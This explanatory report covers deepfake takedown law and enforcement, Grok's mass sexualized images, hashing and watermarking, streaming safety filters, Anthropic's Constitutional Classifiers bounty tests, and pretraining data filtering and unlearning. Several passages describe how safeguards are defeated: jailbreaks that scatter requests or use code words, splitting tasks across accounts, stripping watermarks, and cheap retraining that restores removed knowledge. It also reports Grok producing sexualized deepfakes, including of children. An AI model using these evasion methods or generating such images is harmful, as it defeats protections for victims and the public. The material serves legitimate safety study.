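The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, immediately made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to prepare for their own duties. According to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, a platform must offer a conspicuous way to request removal, remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove duplicates.

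The duty to remove duplicates addresses a failure that Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests. When they reported one copy of an image, X left an identical copy online, even if the same account had posted both. But the law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it is unclear what counts as reasonable efforts.

The value of removal within 48 hours depends on how quickly people would have seen the image. Suppose that the rate of viewing halves every h hours after the image appears. If the platform removes the only public copy after T hours, it prevents this share of all the views the image would have had:

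2^(−T/h)

Unlike the DRM formula, which gave the value protected by delaying the first copy, this formula gives the share of the harm that is still to come when the copy is taken down.

| Time for viewing to halve | Prevented by removal after 20 hours | After 48 hours | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 31% | 6% | 0% |
| One week | 92% | 82% | 13% |
| One year | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96% |

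These half-lives are hypothetical, but the first row may be realistic for a post that followers see in their feeds. Li and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within 30 hours. The last row better fits an image that strangers find by searching for the victim's name, so removing it is worthwhile even after months.

In the formula, T starts when someone posts the image, but the law's 48 hours start when the victim reports it. If she takes a week to find the image, a platform that meets the deadline may still leave it up for nine days. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li said that survivors still have to search for the images, document and report them, and start again when the images reappear on another site.

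The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much. They risk a fine for leaving up an image they should have removed, but are immune if they remove a lawful one in good faith. In Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University calls the result "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against transgender people, sex workers who consented to their images, and political speech.

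The Act covers only intimate images, so it doesn't apply to other kinds of impersonation. A bill to let people report AI deepfakes for removal cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2026, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Some senators wanted to resolve free speech concerns before a full vote.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the platforms' duties on May 19, 2026, and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Orrick reports that the agency wrote to at least 15 large technology companies the week before and opened a complaint website on the day the duties took effect.

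The FTC then warned 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It said these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. On September 23, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints about platforms that had missed the deadline.

Prosecutors have meanwhile pursued people and websites. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, an advocacy group that supported the law, describes the first conviction. James Strahler, who had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, pleaded guilty in April. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to Cole's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). His crimes also involved real sexual images and threats of violence, so his sentence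 doesn't show what someone would get for publishing a fake alone. The government has also seized two domains that hosted sexual deepfakes, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com.

None of these actions penalized a mainstream platform for missing the 48-hour deadline, and they don't show how often platforms meet it. In the week before the compliance deadline, Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store. It didn't test whether anyone acted on a report. Techdirt has urged platforms to publish their takedown figures. Repeating the 2024 audit could also show whether X now treats nudity reports as seriously as copyright ones.

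### Matching copies by hash

Platforms compare hashes, short codes that software computes from images, to find duplicates without needing a new report for each one. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. Perceptual hashes are designed to stay similar when images look similar.

A simple perceptual hash works as follows:

1. The software shrinks the image to a grid of eight by eight grey squares.
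2. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a code of 64 digits.
3. It compares this code with the codes of known images and counts the digits that differ.
4. If the number of differences is within a set limit, it treats the images as a match.

A higher limit catches more edited copies but also more innocent images. If the codes were random, two unrelated images would differ in ten digits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. With a million known images in the database, about 1% of innocent uploads would match at least one of them. Lowering the limit to five digits would cut that share to less than one in two million, but more edited copies would get through. Real images aren't random and commercial systems use more sophisticated codes, but the same trade-off applies.

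Platforms have long used PhotoDNA to check uploads, before anyone else can see them, against known images of child sexual abuse. StopNCII does something similar for intimate images of adults. These are harder to screen because a platform can't tell from a nude picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, so somebody has to report the image before its hash can go into the database.

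Hash matching can fail if someone edits the image enough before uploading it again. Using AI to generate a new fake of the same person is an even easier way to avoid a match. The new image may have a completely different hash, and the Act's duty to find duplicates covers only known identical copies, so the victim has to report it as a new image.

### The Grok images

At the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. With AI assistance, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized, which scales up to about three million images. CCDH estimated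 that around 23,000 of these depicted children.

Because the sample was so large, sampling error would change the total by only about 30,000 images either way, and classification errors matter more. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million as non-consensual, but CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photos and did not determine whether the people pictured had consented.

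X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. These changes could reduce the number of new images but did not remove those already online. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children that CCDH had found were still publicly accessible, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH's scaling implies that its sample contained about 100 such images, so about 30 were still up.

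Either X or users removed the other 70 or so from public view within about two weeks of posting. This prevented further views on X, but anyone who had saved an image still had it.

Individual reports are badly suited to an episode of this size. At one minute per image, a moderator would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to review three million images. X had a better option. Its sister product had made the images and posted them from a known account, so X could search that account's posts directly. A platform can't do this for fakes that its users make with other companies' tools.

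### Other websites and private copies

Removing images from one site may also send the people who share them to another. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted weekly posts on 4chan and two other forums from November 2024 to September 2025 to see what happened after two events. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual fakes, shut down a week later.

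To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined other pornographic sections of each forum into a weighted average that had followed the deepfake section's activity before April. After the two events, posting in the deepfake sections rose above this benchmark:

| Forum | Section | Extra posts per week |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan | Adult requests | 3,294 |
| Website A | AI, fakes and deepfakes | 737 |
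| Website B | AI-generated | 103 |

The results are stronger evidence that activity didn't collapse than that the law or the shutdown increased it. On Website A, the rise began in March, before either event. 4chan had been offline for much of the second half of April. The study also had only ten sections of 4chan to compare, too few to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Two other sections of Website B showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't follow individual users, so they inferred from the timing that people had moved from MrDeepfakes.

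The study's data end eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, so it could test responses to the expected requirement but not to its enforcement. It found no evidence that the three forums were taking images down. A removal duty does little on a site that ignores it, unless the authorities can seize the site's domain or stop suppliers from serving it. MrDeepfakes said it closed because a critical service provider had stopped serving it.

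In the same study's sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, argues that earlier research overlooked the shift towards private individuals because their images are scattered, spread less widely and attract little public attention.

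Audits of public platforms also miss images shared in private. Fakes of classmates may circulate in a private group, sometimes as disappearing messages, where the victim can't find them to report. A platform could therefore remove every reported image within an hour and get a perfect audit score, even if most people who know the victim had already seen the picture in a group chat. Audits of removals can't count the copies on people's phones either, though surveys of victims and evidence from seized devices could give a rough idea of how many there are.

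### Watermarks and fingerprints

A takedown removes only the copies that someone has found. Hidden marks in an image may help to find more copies or identify who made them. Watermarks like those the record companies tried could let platforms label an image as AI-generated or block its upload. A fingerprint is a mark that is different in each copy and identifies that copy's source, such as the customer who bought it.

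Biddle and colleagues expected watermarks to fail and saw fewer technical problems with fingerprints. One reason is that a fingerprint's key is easier to keep secret. A watermark is useful only if many devices can read it, and in most designs every detector contains the same secret key. Once someone extracts that key from one device, others can use it to build tools that remove the watermark. With a fingerprint, only the publisher needs to read the mark, so the key never has to leave the publisher's computers.

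An attacker who has a watermark detector can keep editing an image until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Without a fingerprint detector, they can't be sure they have removed the fingerprint, so they may hesitate to share the image.

Customers can weaken fingerprints by averaging their copies. If n customers each have a copy of the same film with a different mark, averaging leaves the film the same but reduces each mark to 1/n of its original strength, or 20% for five customers. Biddle and colleagues considered such attacks very damaging. They also expected fingerprints to be hard to use in court because detection is statistical and sometimes accuses the wrong person.

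AI-generated images are somewhat better suited to fingerprints than films are. The service normally makes each image for one user, so there are no differently marked copies to average. A user could instead average many of their own images, which would reveal the mark if the service added exactly the same pattern to each. The service can prevent this by varying the pattern with the image.

A company that keeps records may not need a hidden mark. It can store a hash of every image it generates with the account name, then compare a fake found elsewhere with these hashes. Account records have already helped police. Techdirt reports arrests of people accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. These arrests can't withdraw the images, but they can stop the same people from making more and may deter others.

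### What survives a screenshot

Some AI companies and camera makers attach signed provenance data to their images. This data records how an image was made or edited, and its cryptographic signature reveals any later change to the record or the image. The signature is hard to forge, but people can easily remove it along with the record, even by accident. A screenshot or a photograph of the screen creates a new file without the record, and many websites remove the data when a user uploads an image.

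Missing provenance data doesn't show whether an image is fake, because most genuine photos lack it too. The system works best for people who want to prove where an image came from, such as a news agency publishing a photo, and does little to stop someone from hiding that an image is fake.

A mark hidden in the pixels is more likely to survive a screenshot because the screenshot copies the pixels. Resizing and compression can weaken it. Photographing the screen does more damage, since it changes the angle, brightness and colours and adds a pattern from the screen's own pixels. The detector has to estimate the distortion before it can read the mark. Biddle and colleagues thought in 2002 that searching for the right distortion would quickly become impractical. Researchers have since trained neural networks to read marks despite simulated distortions of this kind, so a mark can survive a photograph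 if its designers prepared for that.

| Method | After a screenshot | After a photograph of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | No match | No match |
| Perceptual hash | Usually still matches | May match if the software corrects the angle and cropping |
| Signed provenance data | Lost | Lost |
| Mark hidden in the pixels | Can survive | Can survive if designed for it, but less reliably |

The table describes ordinary copying by someone who isn't trying to remove the mark. A determined person can also blur the image, add noise or have another AI model redraw it, and a mark that survives a phone camera may not survive these changes. Companies that claim their marks are robust should therefore specify which ones they tested. Someone who runs an open-weight image model on their own computer can switch off the step that adds the mark.

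## Experiments on stopping harmful text before it is shown

Withholding a harmful answer avoids the analog hole, because a camera can't record text that never left the provider's servers. This works only when the provider's filter detects the harmful answer in time. Researchers have measured how often filters do so, how early in the answer they detect harm, and how many harmless answers they block by mistake.

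### The cost of checking first

Users have to wait if a provider checks text before showing it, but if the provider shows the text first, they can see harmful content before the filter catches it.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a guide to its software for filtering chatbots, describes a setting that controls whether users see text before it is checked. The software handles an answer in chunks of 200 tokens. By default, it sends each chunk to the user and then checks it, so the user has already received any chunk that fails. With the setting reversed, the user never sees a blocked chunk but has to wait for the checks. In both modes, the filter rechecks the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, which helps it evaluate sentences that span two chunks.

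AWS and Microsoft chose the opposite default, checking text before sending it. AWS says this also makes its filtering more accurate. At launch, Microsoft offered its faster, asynchronous filter only to customers it had approved to modify their filters.

Users notice the wait. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, across 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The streamed requests used NVIDIA's default, which shows text before checking it, so the test didn't measure how much of the three-second gain would remain if the software checked each chunk first.

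### An example of exposure and delay

Suppose a harmful answer is 500 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens a second, so the full answer takes 10 seconds. The length is realistic, since answers in a sample of Claude conversations averaged 607 tokens. Suppose also that the filter runs in negligible time and recognizes the harm after reading 18% of the answer, the average in an experiment described below.

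| What the provider does | Tokens the user sees | Added wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the whole answer, then shows it if it passes | 0 | 10 seconds |
| Shows the answer as the model writes it and checks at the end | 500, over 10 seconds | None |
| Shows the answer as the model writes it and stops at 18% | 90 | None |
| Keeps the display 90 tokens behind the model and stops at 18% | 0 | 1.8 seconds |

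The method in the second row resembles that of the chatbots that delete finished answers. In the last row, the user waits 1.8 seconds only once, because the text then appears at its normal speed. But this method works only if the filter reacts by the 90th token. If it reacts at the 200th, the user has already seen 110 tokens.

The 18% average is also a poor guide to short answers, where all the harmful content may be in one line. In a 20-token answer, 18% is fewer than four tokens, which is too few to judge. The provider can hold such an answer until it is complete, which takes less than half a second at this speed.

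### Scoring each token

The 18% figure comes from Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*. They built the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as the model produces it. To train and test it, they collected about 29,000 prompts with responses, roughly 12,800 of which were harmful. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or benign, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words.

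These labels are crude, because a harmless noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as a dangerous one. But they do show that harmful responses are rarely harmful throughout. Fewer than half the sentences and about a third of the words in those responses received the label.

A monitor that has read only part of an answer has to guess at the rest. To help it, Li and colleagues trained it alongside a second scorer that judges the complete response. Let H be the second scorer's probability that the whole response is harmful, and T the highest score the monitor gives to any token. One part of the training pushes this expression towards 1:

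1 − H + H × T

If H is 0.9 and the monitor has found nothing suspicious, with T at 0.2, the expression equals 0.28. If T is 0.95 instead, it equals 0.955. Training therefore penalizes the monitor for passing every word of a response that is harmful as a whole. The researchers remove the second scorer before using the monitor.

The monitor stops an answer when it has counted k harmful tokens. The choice of k affects two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful answer that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless answer that it stops. Researchers usually report them through two related measures. Precision is the share of stopped answers that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the filter stops. The F1 score combines them:

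F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, but recall fell from about 99% to 91%. A children's service might therefore choose a low k, while a company running a customer-service chatbot might accept more misses to avoid interrupting customers.

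Three sizes of the monitor achieved macro F1 scores between 0.956 and 0.979. They caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. The largest version missed 2.8% of harmful responses and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. Training on unfinished text made a large difference. A model of the same size trained only on complete responses stopped 37% of harmless responses when the researchers applied it to partial text.

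Even an error rate of 2.3% would be a problem in practice. Nearly half the responses in the collection were harmful, whereas most real users ask for nothing dangerous. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, a filter with these error rates would stop about 970 harmful answers and about 23,000 harmless ones in every million. A provider would probably make the filter less sensitive, and it would then miss more harmful answers.

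A provider that keeps the display slightly behind the model most needs to know how far the filter's reaction lags behind the first harmful words. The 18% figure doesn't measure this. In one of the paper's examples, a response explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities before turning to a guide for poachers. Showing that opening explanation would do no harm.

### Predicting where an answer is heading

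Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that lag in *Predict, Don't React*. Their filter, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. In their example, an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most plausible continuations would.

To create the training data, the researchers took unfinished answers and had four language models complete each one four times. Another model scored the 16 completed answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the average became the target StreamGuard was trained to predict. If 12 completions scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target, even if it comes from an answer that turned out to be harmful, because almost anything can follow it.

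StreamGuard doesn't need to generate completions once it is in use. The filters Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than a fairly small language model takes to generate one token. The delay in the earlier example therefore comes mostly from waiting for enough text to judge, so faster computers would not remove it.

The timing test used 813 unsafe answers in which the first unsafe sentence was marked:

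| Filter | Stopped by the end of that sentence | Stopped later | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, largest version | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict version of the same size | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard's F1 on this test was 0.975, but every answer was unsafe, so a filter that stopped everything would have scored a perfect 1. Its average F1 of 0.819 on six tests that included safe answers is a better measure. Qwen3Guard averaged 0.804 on those tests. The best filters that read the whole answer first averaged 0.836, so waiting for the end still gives slightly better results.

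In this test, a stop counted as timely if it came by the end of the unsafe sentence, which was the first sentence in 91% of the answers. A service that displayed text immediately could therefore show the user a complete unsafe sentence before a timely stop. Holding back one sentence would prevent this and, at the speed in the example, would add a wait of 0.6 seconds for a 30-token sentence.

StreamGuard also stopped 4.5% of the harmless answers in a set chosen for their resemblance to unsafe ones. When the researchers trained it on the worst of the 16 completions instead of the average, it missed only 3.8% of unsafe answers, but the share of these harmless answers it stopped rose to 6.8%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the same trade-off in industry, where systems tuned to catch more harm often also refuse harmless requests.

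### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The tests of these two filters used fixed collections of text, so nobody was adapting their requests to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Anthropic paid people to try to get past it.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. It might permit high-school chemistry but forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates example conversations from the list. The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples, disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on the results. If a new danger emerges, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

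In the original paper, this system's output classifier predicts at every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and the service stops the stream when the prediction passes a threshold. Kavumba and colleagues also describe the classifiers as trained on partial answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the system, like most others, needs the complete answer, but this contradicts the original paper.

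Sharma and colleagues used 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts to test whether the classifier reacted soon enough. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. For each answer that the output classifier caught, the researchers kept only the text that would have been streamed before the block, and a language model judged it. In 117 cases (1.17% of all attempts), the user would already have received something harmful. Together with the 3.3% that the system didn't block, up to about 4.5% of the attempts could have succeeded at least in part.

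For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

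The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a public product. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic says this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the attacks were automated. Anthropic also says that a bug bounty on this first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak, whereas the 2025 paper reports none in its own programme.

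One report in that programme at first seemed to answer every question because of a fault in the service, which continued to send up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. At 50 tokens a second, that is more than two and a half seconds of text.

### How much partial protection helps

A filter that misses some answers may still protect against a project that requires many of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process made up of several steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with detailed help from a model and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume that the classifiers let through detailed help for 60% of steps and partial help for the rest. The chance of completing one step is then:

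0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of success falls from 95% to 77% for a single step, but from about 60% (0.95^10) to about 7% (0.77^10) for a process with ten steps. Withholding some of the answers therefore hinders a long project much more than a search for one missing fact.

In the model, the steps are independent and nobody gets a second try. A real person could notice a failure and ask a follow-up question, so the true benefit is probably smaller. The person may also find a jailbreak that works on every step, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

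### A cheaper and stronger successor

Cunningham and colleagues kept attacking the first system and found two general weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble it, which got past the classifier that checked prompts. An attacker could also have the model answer in agreed code words, which seemed harmless when a classifier checked only the answer.

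Such tricks can make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 49% under one attack of this kind and 32% under another. Since the drop depends on the attack, attackers may be able to find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can recognize the code. This needed 50% more computing power. To save money, they added a cheaper first check that covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive classifier. It can be allowed many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

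In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations and converts it into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

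During training, the probe's score is an average over 16 tokens, so a single odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. Averaging might also make it harder to catch harmful text that is only a few words long, although the probe also takes the preceding conversation into account.

Paid attackers tested each version with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if the version under attack answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The table shows how much computation each version used relative to the first.

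| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

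Anthropic says the final system costs roughly 1% as much to run as the model itself, which removes one of the main reasons to show text before checking it. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026. It is low, but a service with ten million requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them.

The improvement in security is less certain because the attackers found so few high-risk attacks. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, and the attempts were independent, the last would do this well or better by chance about one time in seven.

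Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. For the two-stage system without the probe, bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A clean result in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with more skill or money would fail. The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5's clean result in the tests by Timm and colleagues.

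### Misses and repeated attempts

Withholding harmful text works only when the filter detects it, and no theory guarantees that a fast filter can recognize every disguised request. One high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts is a low rate, and the provider may notice the failed attempts and close the account before an attacker succeeds.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can easily get around classifiers made by prompting a language model if they divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless, or spread the requests over several accounts. Each answer may then pass the classifier, even though the answers together would not.

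The Forum recommends keeping logs so that developers can search later for patterns that the live filter missed, although this means storing conversations that users may want deleted. A search might find a dangerous answer days after the model gave it, when the provider can still act against the account but can't take back the text.

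## Experiments on changing what a model knows or will say

A provider needs to filter answers only because the model can write harmful ones. Developers can also change the model itself by keeping it from learning certain things, making it forget them, or training it to decline requests about them. These three approaches differ mainly in what an attacker must do to undo them.

| Aim | What the developer does | What undoes it |
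|---|---|---|
| The model never learns something | Removes the relevant text before pretraining | Training the model on the missing text, or putting the missing facts in the prompt |
| The model forgets something | Trains it further to disrupt what it learned | A short period of retraining, often on little text |
| The model declines | Trains it on examples of refusals | A jailbreak, or retraining on a few examples |

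Retraining requires the weights or access to a service for fine-tuning them.

### Keeping biology out of the training text

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models were otherwise alike, so any large difference in their knowledge came from the filtering.

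The full filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. Software searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it scored as too risky.

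The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the third step and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the more specialized text in the final phase. With the classifier, the filter removed only 5% of that specialized text, so the stricter version discarded many documents that the classifier would have kept.

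O'Brien and colleagues tested the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, and guessing would give 25%. But a model that always chose the longest option would score 46% without knowing any biology, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

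### How much retraining the filter withstood

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on the risky biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models improved but remained well below the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but the attack is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such training run takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. They estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The true cost may be slightly higher, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* had not fully caught up when training ended. But even a model ten times larger would cost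 only about ten times as much to train on the same text.

Finding the right text may be harder than paying for the computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and documents, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to produce. Producing a collection that taught someone to make an actual weapon would require rarer expertise, although nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be.

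The filter's more basic weakness is that it can't stop a model from using facts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A chatbot with a search tool can find such documents itself, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, counts online retrieval as a limit on what any change to training can guarantee.

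Circuit breaking, a second safeguard, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. It kept the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, using documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This added no clear protection beyond filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still familiarized the models with the subject, making answers easier to guess.

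### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the model's score on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss on harmless tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing alone would score 25%:

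(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model therefore kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model that could give real help. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

To improve the filter, the researchers compared several classifiers on artificial examples they had generated of harmful and harmless documents. A large model with written instructions did best, but when they added it to the filter as a second check, the trained model unexpectedly had slightly more knowledge of weapons than it did without any filtering. The artificial examples probably differ too much from real web pages for the comparison to predict how well a filter works.

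### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents from training data can discard harmless text and still leave dangerous fragments behind. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short phrases inside English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model could read the unwanted tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

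The models were too small to be dangerous (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters), so the researchers removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology. The largest model with placeholders scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly below normal on biology, and at normal levels on other subjects.

The researchers also measured how much training the filter cancelled out. An unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model with placeholders did. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

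Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text, while a larger model has room for specialized facts and so loses more when those are missing from the training text.

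### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models in biotechnology, and developers usually release the weights. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed its predictions for other proteins. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. A model can therefore do worse on average and still be capable with a particular virus.

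Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing time. This took 14 to 24 billion billion calculations, less than 0.5% of the about 5,700 billion billion needed to train the largest model originally. That total is an estimate based on a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token. Viral protein sequences are also easier to obtain than a good collection of documents about weapons, so the data would be less of an obstacle.

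### Making a model forget

Developers can't filter the training data of a model they have already trained, so they may try to unlearn part of it. A standard method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It needs two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on subjects to keep, and works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a random direction, u, in the space of the model's activations.
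2. As the model reads text to forget, training adjusts some of its weights to push its activations towards u, which has no useful meaning.
3. As it reads text to keep, training holds the activations close to those of the original model.

In simplified form, the training tries to minimize:

‖h_new(forget) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h_new(keep) − h_old(keep)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after unlearning, c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly the training protects the other subjects. When someone asks about the forgotten subject, the rest of the model receives something close to noise.

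Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering by retraining each model on medical text until it matched one that had never lost the subject. The model with RMU started out much worse at medicine than the filtered ones but recovered almost immediately once retraining began. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed one-thirteenth as much text as the model with placeholders and about two-thirds as much as the model trained on filtered documents. The second difference is much smaller than the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering documents over later safeguards. The studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, so the benefit of filtering documents is uncertain.

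Recovery was probably quick because most of the knowledge was still there. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them in place. Retraining then only has to remove the wrapper. In *Deep Ignorance*, even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company could remove the safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own work. The same training didn't teach the filtered models the biology they were missing.

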